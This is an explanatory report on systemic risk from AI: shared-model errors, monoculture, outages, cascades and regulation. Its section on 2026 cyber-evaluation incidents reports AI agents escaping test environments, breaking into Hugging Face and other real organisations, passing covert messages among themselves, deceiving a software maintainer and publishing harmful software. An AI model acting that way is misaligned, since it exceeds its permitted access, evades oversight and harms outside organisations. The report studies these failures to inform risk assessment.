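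Firms can replace an input more easily when they have more time. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did so within months. The season also helped, because Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian supplies had stopped at the end of March 2022, Germany's storage would still have been about 25 percent full after the following winter. In Japan, industrial production fell by 13.4 percent in April 2011, and its growth rate took about a year to recover. An early version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to form new links, but finding and testing a new supplier takes time.

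Substitution also requires spare capacity somewhere. Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas when the crisis began, so it relied on terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The rest of the European Union also used less gas, which freed some for Germany. But world supplies of liquefied gas could not grow quickly, so European buyers got extra cargoes by outbidding customers elsewhere. Part of the shortage therefore moved to other countries, and an assessor who looked only at Germany would have missed it.

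People must also have a reason to adapt. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, argued that good policy was essential to the German outcome, because the forecast assumed that prices would still encourage people to save gas. Suppose a household normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents, taking its bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would reduce the bill to €1,200, but the household would save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. Germany instead gave households a credit based on their past consumption, worth €1,040 in this example. The household's bill would be €1,460, and it would still save the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut.

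This preparation can begin only when somebody knows which link is at risk. Germany's government, gas companies and households knew months ahead that Russian gas might stop, and roughly how much they would have to replace. A Japanese manufacturer two supply links from the disaster area might not have learned that it depended on a damaged factory until its own supplier stopped delivering.

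## Many users of one AI model or one provider

Customers of AI services can share weaknesses without knowing it, just as a manufacturer may learn only during a disruption that two of its suppliers depend on the same factory. Customers of one provider, or of several providers that rent the same computers, can all lose service at once. Even while the service runs normally, customers who use the same model or similar models can all act on the same mistake.

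Staff usually notice an outage within minutes and start looking for a substitute, but they may not notice a shared error for months. A model that gets 1 percent of an organisation's decisions wrong for a year affects about as many decisions as an 88-hour outage. A second provider can help during an outage but does little about an error that both providers' models make.

### A better algorithm can make everyone worse off

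Algorithmic monoculture can mean that many decision-makers share one algorithm, or that they use different models that make the same errors. Hacker and colleagues treat these as separate levels of systemic risk, because only a shared algorithm creates a single point of failure.

The usual worry about a shared algorithm is that a rare shock will hit all its users at once, as a disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

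In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm. The two staffs make mistakes independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

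Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm does so 70, 15 and 15 percent of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 44 percent | 40.5 percent |
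| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5 percent | 42.5 percent |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 44 percent if both had kept using their staff. The chance falls because the firms lose an independent second opinion. When the first firm's staff overlook the outstanding candidate, the second firm's staff hire that person 70 percent of the time. When the shared algorithm overlooks the candidate for the first firm, the second firm hires that person only half the time.

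Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is a preference for the first position. If π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in π, the condition is:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

This condition means that even when the two rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than the second. So if the two rankings are equally accurate, a firm that hires second does better with its own ranking than with a copy of its competitor's. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, means that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

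If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, the firms would do better with the algorithm if it ranked the outstanding candidate last less than 12 percent of the time.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in their scores follow a normal or Laplace distribution. The first condition can fail with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, and it never holds in the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model, where sharing an algorithm does no harm.

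The losses in these examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the hired workers were worth about 4 percent less than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the loss was about 0.2 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in that setting. None of these models includes a sudden shock, so they provide little evidence about tail risk.

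### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Companies can choose among many AI models, which would protect them from monoculture if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by looking at questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

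| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

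Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well applicants' résumés suited particular jobs. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not be entirely due to error.

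More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company had the stronger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

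*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in simulated financial markets and found that failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. The effect could be stronger or weaker in real markets.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasts. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everybody makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

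### How much of the agreement is just hard questions?

Two models can fail together without sharing any particular flaw. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and each model gets 2 percent of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each gets 38 percent wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 20 percent. Even if their mistakes are independent on questions of the same difficulty, both models will be wrong on about 7.2 percent of questions, rather than the 4 percent found by multiplying their overall error rates.

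Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards, adjusting for difficulty. Most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Two of the three had worked on the earlier studies of monoculture described above, so they were partly correcting their own field.

The correction has its own problem, because the researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. Excess correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too similar for the test to detect a shared weakness.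 Some excess correlation remained among the more varied Hugging Face models, and it seemed to follow model families and developers.

The format of a test can also mislead. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors came from a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

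Models can also easily exceed Kim and colleagues' random-guessing baseline, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. If a question requires converting miles to kilometres, many people who get it wrong will have forgotten to convert. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers match. It also separates the chance that two models are both wrong from the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. The distinction matters because a customer who compares two models' answers will notice when they differ but miss a mistake that both share.

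Adjusting for difficulty is most useful to researchers studying why models fail together. A hospital choosing a second model needs the unadjusted figure, because a second model doesn't protect a patient with an unusual condition if the case is too hard for both models. The hospital should measure that figure on its own cases, since a leaderboard may contain a different mix of easy and hard ones.

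### What a second vendor adds

Suppose a bank uses one vendor's model to check payments and a second vendor's model to check the first. Each gets 10 percent of difficult cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of those cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model catches 45 percent of the first model's mistakes instead of 90 percent. A correlation that high is plausible for some tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's results had a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others. Gemini was the model least similar to the rest.

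The bank might do better with a less accurate check that makes different mistakes. If a simple set of rules gets 20 percent of the difficult cases wrong, and its errors are independent of the model's, both fail in only 2 percent of them.

Choosing a model from another family somewhat reduces the risk of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 freely downloadable (open-weight) models from five families. It used probes, tools that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but a shared blind spot remained.

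Different products can also use models derived from the same larger model. Developers often build a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the smaller model can inherit weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A market with dozens of models may therefore have far fewer independent defences than models.

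A second vendor is more useful in an outage, if it doesn't rely on the same data centre or cloud company and has room for new customers. Suppose two providers serve equal numbers of customers and each can handle 20 percent more work than usual. If one fails, the other can take only a fifth of the displaced customers. A backup contract that works when one customer tests it could therefore fail when everybody needs it at once, unless it reserves capacity.

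### Three outages and what limited them

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. CrowdStrike's software tried to read data that wasn't there, and because it runs at the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Their users included airlines, hospitals and banks.

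CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many organisations needed days to recover because technicians had to repair machines one by one. Parametrix, which models cloud risks for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its own loss at $500 million.

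Several things limited the damage. The fault did not affect Macs, Linux computers, or Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes. The update did not destroy data, and technicians could remove it with a simple but slow procedure. CrowdStrike said that about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online within ten days.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Snapchat and some banks' services. Two automated programs that maintained the network addresses of a database service interfered with each other and left its main address blank. Other Amazon services needed that database, so the fault spread to them. Amazon restored the database in about three hours but took about 15 hours to return everything to normal.

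The fault was in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and most services that ran entirely in other regions kept working. Customers also did not have to repair their own computers. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million from the outage. Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike failure implies insured losses of roughly $540 million to $1.1 billion.

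The AI outage of 3 September 2026 was short, and many users could wait or do the work themselves. Organisations become less able to do the work themselves as they stop employing people who know how.

In all three cases, the damage depended on both how many customers shared the supplier and how people recovered. An assessor who records only a provider's market share, or only how long its own systems were down, would miss the difference between waiting for a server to restart and sending technicians to thousands of offices.

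### What regulators are doing

In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), called for preparations for simultaneous disruption. The FSB (2026) published the letter on 31 August, before their meeting in North Carolina. Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI, because advanced models can find and exploit software flaws faster and more cheaply. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Bailey thought AI-enabled cyberattacks could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because the system relies on a few technology providers.

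Bailey also told firms to make sure they can restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. Martin compares this with a scenario in Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. CrowdStrike's customers still had their data, so their recovery is a poor guide to how long it would take to recover from such an attack.

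Out-Law News' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder* reported that Bailey is also concerned that many countries have no procedures for managing the release of advanced models. The FSB cannot impose such procedures, because it coordinates national authorities rather than supervising firms.

The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) warned that AI could uncover so many flaws that firms and their suppliers would have to install repairs much faster and more often. Hurried changes cause errors and outages, so this could become a source of systemic risk even if nobody exploited the flaws. The CrowdStrike failure, which began with a security company's routine update, shows how this could happen.

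Financial supervisors have traditionally regulated banks and left them to manage their own suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets European supervisors designate technology providers as critical to finance. They can then inspect a provider, make recommendations and impose daily fines if it refuses to cooperate. If a provider does not fix a serious problem, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

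In Britain, a 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate companies as critical third parties if their failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set rules for the services those companies provide to the financial sector, demand information from them and take enforcement action.

European supervisors have also issued a statement advising firms on AI, which includes measures that firms can raise with technology suppliers (Slaughter and May, 2026). Australia's financial regulator has begun assessing how banks and insurers manage their reliance on common technology platforms, according to Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*.

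These measures deal mainly with cyberattacks and outages. A provider could pass every test of its backup systems while its model gave a hundred banks the same bad advice. The European and British powers also depend on a provider's importance to finance, so they might not cover a company that is critical to the country as a whole but only moderately important to each of its banks, hospitals and water utilities.

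The American advocacy group ARI (2026) assessed AI infrastructure against the criteria for official status as critical infrastructure, including whether its disruption would be debilitating and whether existing rules are adequate. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications, while data centres themselves need power, water and telecommunications.

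Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to make AI resilient, using established methods for critical technology, while companies are still deciding how to build AI into infrastructure. They compare this period with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and argue that later changes could be prohibitively expensive. They also expect AI to replace workers who could otherwise step in when it fails.

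### Could one good provider be safer than many weak ones?

A large provider can afford security specialists, spare equipment and round-the-clock monitoring that a small hospital cannot. Suppose ten hospitals run their own record systems, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious failure each year. They could instead all use one provider whose chance is 0.5 percent.

| | Ten independent systems | One provider |
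|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals with a failure each year | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that five or more have a failure in the same year | About 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 200 |

The shared provider reduces the average number of failures by 90 percent, but it makes failure at half or more of the hospitals at the same time about 80 times as likely. If each hospital can send patients to its neighbours, ten separate systems may be safer despite failing more often. The single provider is better if a failure at one hospital does the same harm regardless of how many other hospitals are affected.

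The comparison changes if the separate systems are not independent. If all ten hospitals run the same outdated software, and an attack has a 1 percent chance each year of disabling every copy, all ten are twice as likely to fail together as they would be with the single provider. Moving to the provider would then reduce both the average and the tail risk. An assessor therefore needs to know how independent the alternatives are before treating concentration as the greater danger.

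*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly argues that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everybody uses one algorithm. It also rejects the claim that a shared hiring algorithm must leave more people unemployed. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants miss out, although they may be different people. This reasoning does not apply to a lender that approves everybody above a certain score, because the number of loans is not fixed.

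Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms that each used an independent algorithm hired better candidates than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm. But the best results came from a shared system that averaged all the independent algorithms' scores. This system draws on the algorithms' varied assessments but gives every firm the same ranking. The researchers are unsure whether firms could build one in practice, and an outage would still leave every firm without it.

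A provider can reduce that danger by releasing changes to its customers in stages. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to everyone at once, and said afterwards that it would stagger such updates. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and stopped when they crashed, the failure would have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

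## How an AI failure passes from one system to another

Releasing changes in stages limits how many customers receive a faulty product, but those customers can still pass the damage on. This can happen in four ways: one system relies on another's wrong output, automated systems react to each other, a software flaw or attack crosses from one organisation to the next, or staff can no longer do a machine's work when it stops.

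### Wrong output that another system accepts

In 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because it relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the appeals judges thought irregularities in the lawyer's filings suggested the use of generative AI. The error got into the order because the trial judge signed the draft without looking up the cases, and the wife's appeal stopped it from going further.

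Errors accumulate when AI systems work in sequence, even if each system is fairly reliable. Suppose four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, process each insurance claim in turn. If each adds a mistake to 2 percent of claims and none corrects earlier mistakes, about 7.8 percent of claims end up wrong. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten reduces that to about 0.8 percent.

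Experiments with groups of agents also find that checking reduces the harm from errors. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into the work of some agents in six systems. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, translating and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5 percent when one agent supervised others that also consulted each other, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent under two other arrangements. Adding an agent to review messages corrected up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

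Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. By their measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their answers without checking them amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent. A coordinating agent reduced this to 4.4 times. The agents in the first group did not exchange messages, so the larger figure shows the effect of missing checks rather than of errors spreading between agents. It also can't be a general multiplier for failure rates, because multiplying a 6 percent failure rate by 17.2 gives more than 100 percent.

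### Automated systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to close 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their reconstruction of this Flash Crash that September. In outline, it ran as follows:

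1. At 14:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
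3. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. Many firms' automated systems paused because prices were moving so fast. With few buyers left, some shares traded for a cent.

The second step was dangerous because the program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If high-frequency traders pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they create a volume of 10,000, and the program sells another 900 even though no long-term investor has bought anything. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

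An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds at 14:45:28. Buyers returned, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by 15:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from pre-crash levels.

The regulators' choice of trigger is open to dispute. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts when the futures price hit bottom, and it sold the rest as the price recovered. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market with orders he never meant to be filled. American prosecutors said this manipulation had contributed to the crash. How the disruption spread is less in doubt. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also described traders carrying it from one market to others within minutes.

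The programs in the Flash Crash followed fairly simple rules, but AI agents that learn or reason could react to each other less predictably. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, used scenarios to look for such risks before they occur. They defined emergent behaviour as something a whole system does that nobody could deduce from its parts alone. They then reviewed published examples and developed two scenarios, about an electricity grid that relies on AI agents and about social welfare. They also devised Agentology, a graphical notation for showing how agents interact.

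The grid scenario includes trading agents that copy one another and make prices volatile, agents that collude without an explicit agreement, and agents that develop their own ways to communicate. In the welfare scenario, agents end up running a social scoring system that nobody set out to build. Darius and colleagues sorted the risks they found into a taxonomy.

This method can help an assessor find links that testing each agent separately would miss. It doesn't estimate how often the events would happen. An assessor would still need data or simulations to find out whether, for example, a herd of trading agents would cause a small price swing or a blackout.

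### Attacks and flaws that cross organisations

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how far malicious software can travel through ordinary business links. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid the software in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes. It then spread by itself through each firm's internal network, often from a Ukrainian office to offices in other countries, and made computers unusable.

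The NotPetya cyberattack disrupted Ukrainian banks, hospitals and government offices, as well as the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez. Some American hospitals lost their dictation service because the attack had hit its supplier, Nuance. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found in *Pirates without Borders* that the harm passed from the affected firms to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

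Once NotPetya entered a vulnerable network, little stopped it, although Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws it used three months before the attack. Maersk recovered partly through luck, rebuilding its system of user accounts from a copy in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 could have had a similarly wide reach, since an estimated 70 percent of websites use the language. Researchers had found two critical flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) described fears that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily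 limited access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The fixes and temporary closures probably helped, though nobody can know how many attacks they prevented. The defence itself caused some of the disruption, including the temporary closures and perhaps the NSA's outage in November.

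AI can shorten the time available for such repairs. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described a criminal campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, after a first break-in at one organisation. Attackers can use stolen credentials to get into other organisations that accept them.

In December 2026, Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network by themselves. The testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not planted a route for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

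### Models that acted outside their tests in 2026

To test whether models can break into computers, developers and government institutes ask the models to attack simulated companies, often with some safeguards switched off. In several such tests in 2026, models acted against real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

The most serious case began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The agents were looking for answers to a very hard test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

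The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages on an internal software service. One wrong belief then affected many of them. Most already had the answer their test required, but they thought it would not count unless they had found it in the intended way. They shared this belief and kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found the answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

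Each organisation at first saw only part of what was happening. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the software service's outage in early July did not understand their significance. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the agents soon started again.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests four days later.

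Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and the software it distributes was clean. It was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, but saw no evidence of wider harm to those services.

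Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, faster than a defender without such a substitute would have.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that another group of incidents, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had shared causes. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had accidentally left some test environments connected to the internet, and a fictional target had the same name as a real company.

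One of these incidents did spread beyond the model's intended target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a model mistook a public registry for part of the exercise and published harmful software on it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the software. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. The registry's security system removed the software.

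AISI had a separate incident in July, after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. OpenAI (2026) added that one of its models had reused access that another developer's agent had left exposed, so one model's actions had helped another that was supposed to be working independently.

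The developers and testers reported the following consequences:

| Test and models | Outside organisations affected | Furthest harm reported | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, OpenAI models | Hugging Face and several other services | Loss of limited private data and credentials | Hugging Face's security team, then OpenAI's |
| Irregular, Anthropic models | Three organisations that the models broke into, and others that ran the harmful software | Access to several hundred rows of data at one company; harmful software on 15 systems | The registry removed the software; in another case the model stopped itself |
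| Irregular, Google models | Three companies | No damage, according to Google | The model stopped when it recognised real companies |
| Irregular, an OpenAI model | One website | Nothing found beyond the site's own data | Irregular paused the tests |
| AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI models | People and services on the open internet | No real-world harm found | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the tests |

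Google's account comes from Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The table omits Meta's incident because the company was still investigating when Maundrill reported it in August (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026).

How often these incidents occurred depended heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, reached outside organisations. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, about 8 percent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and mistakes in its instructions made some tasks appear impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Neither figure is a reasonable estimate for models in ordinary use, which have more safeguards and different tasks.

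Accounts also differ on whether to blame the models or the tests. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure because its instructions had told the models they had no internet access. But one model continued its attack after recognising that a target was real, while a newer one stopped. OpenAI described its models' behaviour as misaligned, meaning they had pursued something other than what their tasks called for. An assessor has to consider both explanations, because closing the internet connection would have prevented the Irregular incidents but would not make the models safer elsewhere.

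### When nobody can take over

People often stop a cascade by doing a failed machine's work themselves. They can do this only if they have kept the skills, the equipment and enough staff. Otherwise, a fault that should have caused a short delay can disable the whole service.

Air France flight 447 is an extreme example. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The speed readings became reliable again within about a minute, but the crew had lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The failure passed from the sensors to the autopilot and then to the pilots without being contained.

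AI may weaken professional skills even where staff still practise them every day. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

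The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a clinic that loses its AI service performs worse than it did before it bought the service, so its risk register should use the lower figure.

Manual work has also contained some severe failures. In December 2015, attackers disconnected substations in western Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had handled about 80 percent of its usual volume during the ten days it took to rebuild its computers after NotPetya.

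These organisations still had people who knew what to do and equipment they could operate by hand. A company that automates a task can save money by giving up both, and may not notice the loss until the system stops. The company can find out earlier by switching the system off for a day and measuring how much work its staff complete.

### From the laboratory to real sectors

Experiments with AI agents are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often failures will spread through an economy. Researchers usually insert errors on purpose, give agents tasks with known answers and let them exchange messages immediately. A hospital and its suppliers may take days to affect each other, and their staff can question an odd result or find a substitute. The experiments could therefore overstate how far a failure would spread.

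These experiments could also understate the risk. An agent in a short experiment has no reason to look for answers on another company's servers, and a simulated company has no customers to harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked on hard tasks for a long time and exploited connections that the test's designers had not considered.

The finding most likely to carry over is Huang and colleagues' experimental result that an independent check limits the spread of errors. A software maintainer provided such a check in AISI's incident. How much a check helps in practice depends on who carries it out and how much time they have. AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success.

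By early December 2026, no publicly documented AI failure had caused a chain of failures across several sectors. Shared outages had affected customers in many sectors at once, rather than spreading from one sector to another. The evaluation incidents crossed from one organisation to another, and in Anthropic's case to a company that the model had not targeted. But most of the known victims were technology companies, and nobody reported that a hospital, bank or utility had failed as a result. NotPetya did cross several sectors, but people had designed it to spread and destroy.

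Incident records are a weak guide to how many smaller cascades have occurred. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had broken into their systems. Records can also cover only one of the companies involved. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, described a breach at Hugging Face the day before OpenAI disclosed that its tests had caused it. Anyone counting cascades from such entries would have recorded this as one failure at one company.

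## Whether interacting AI harms could add up to a catastrophe

The AI incidents of 2026 were far too small to threaten civilisation. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe on that scale have mostly imagined it starting when one extremely capable system escapes human control. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales argue that more familiar harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses, could lead to an equally severe catastrophe if they made one another worse.

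Both are concerned with existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would all count. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would not, if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

### One decisive event or many smaller ones

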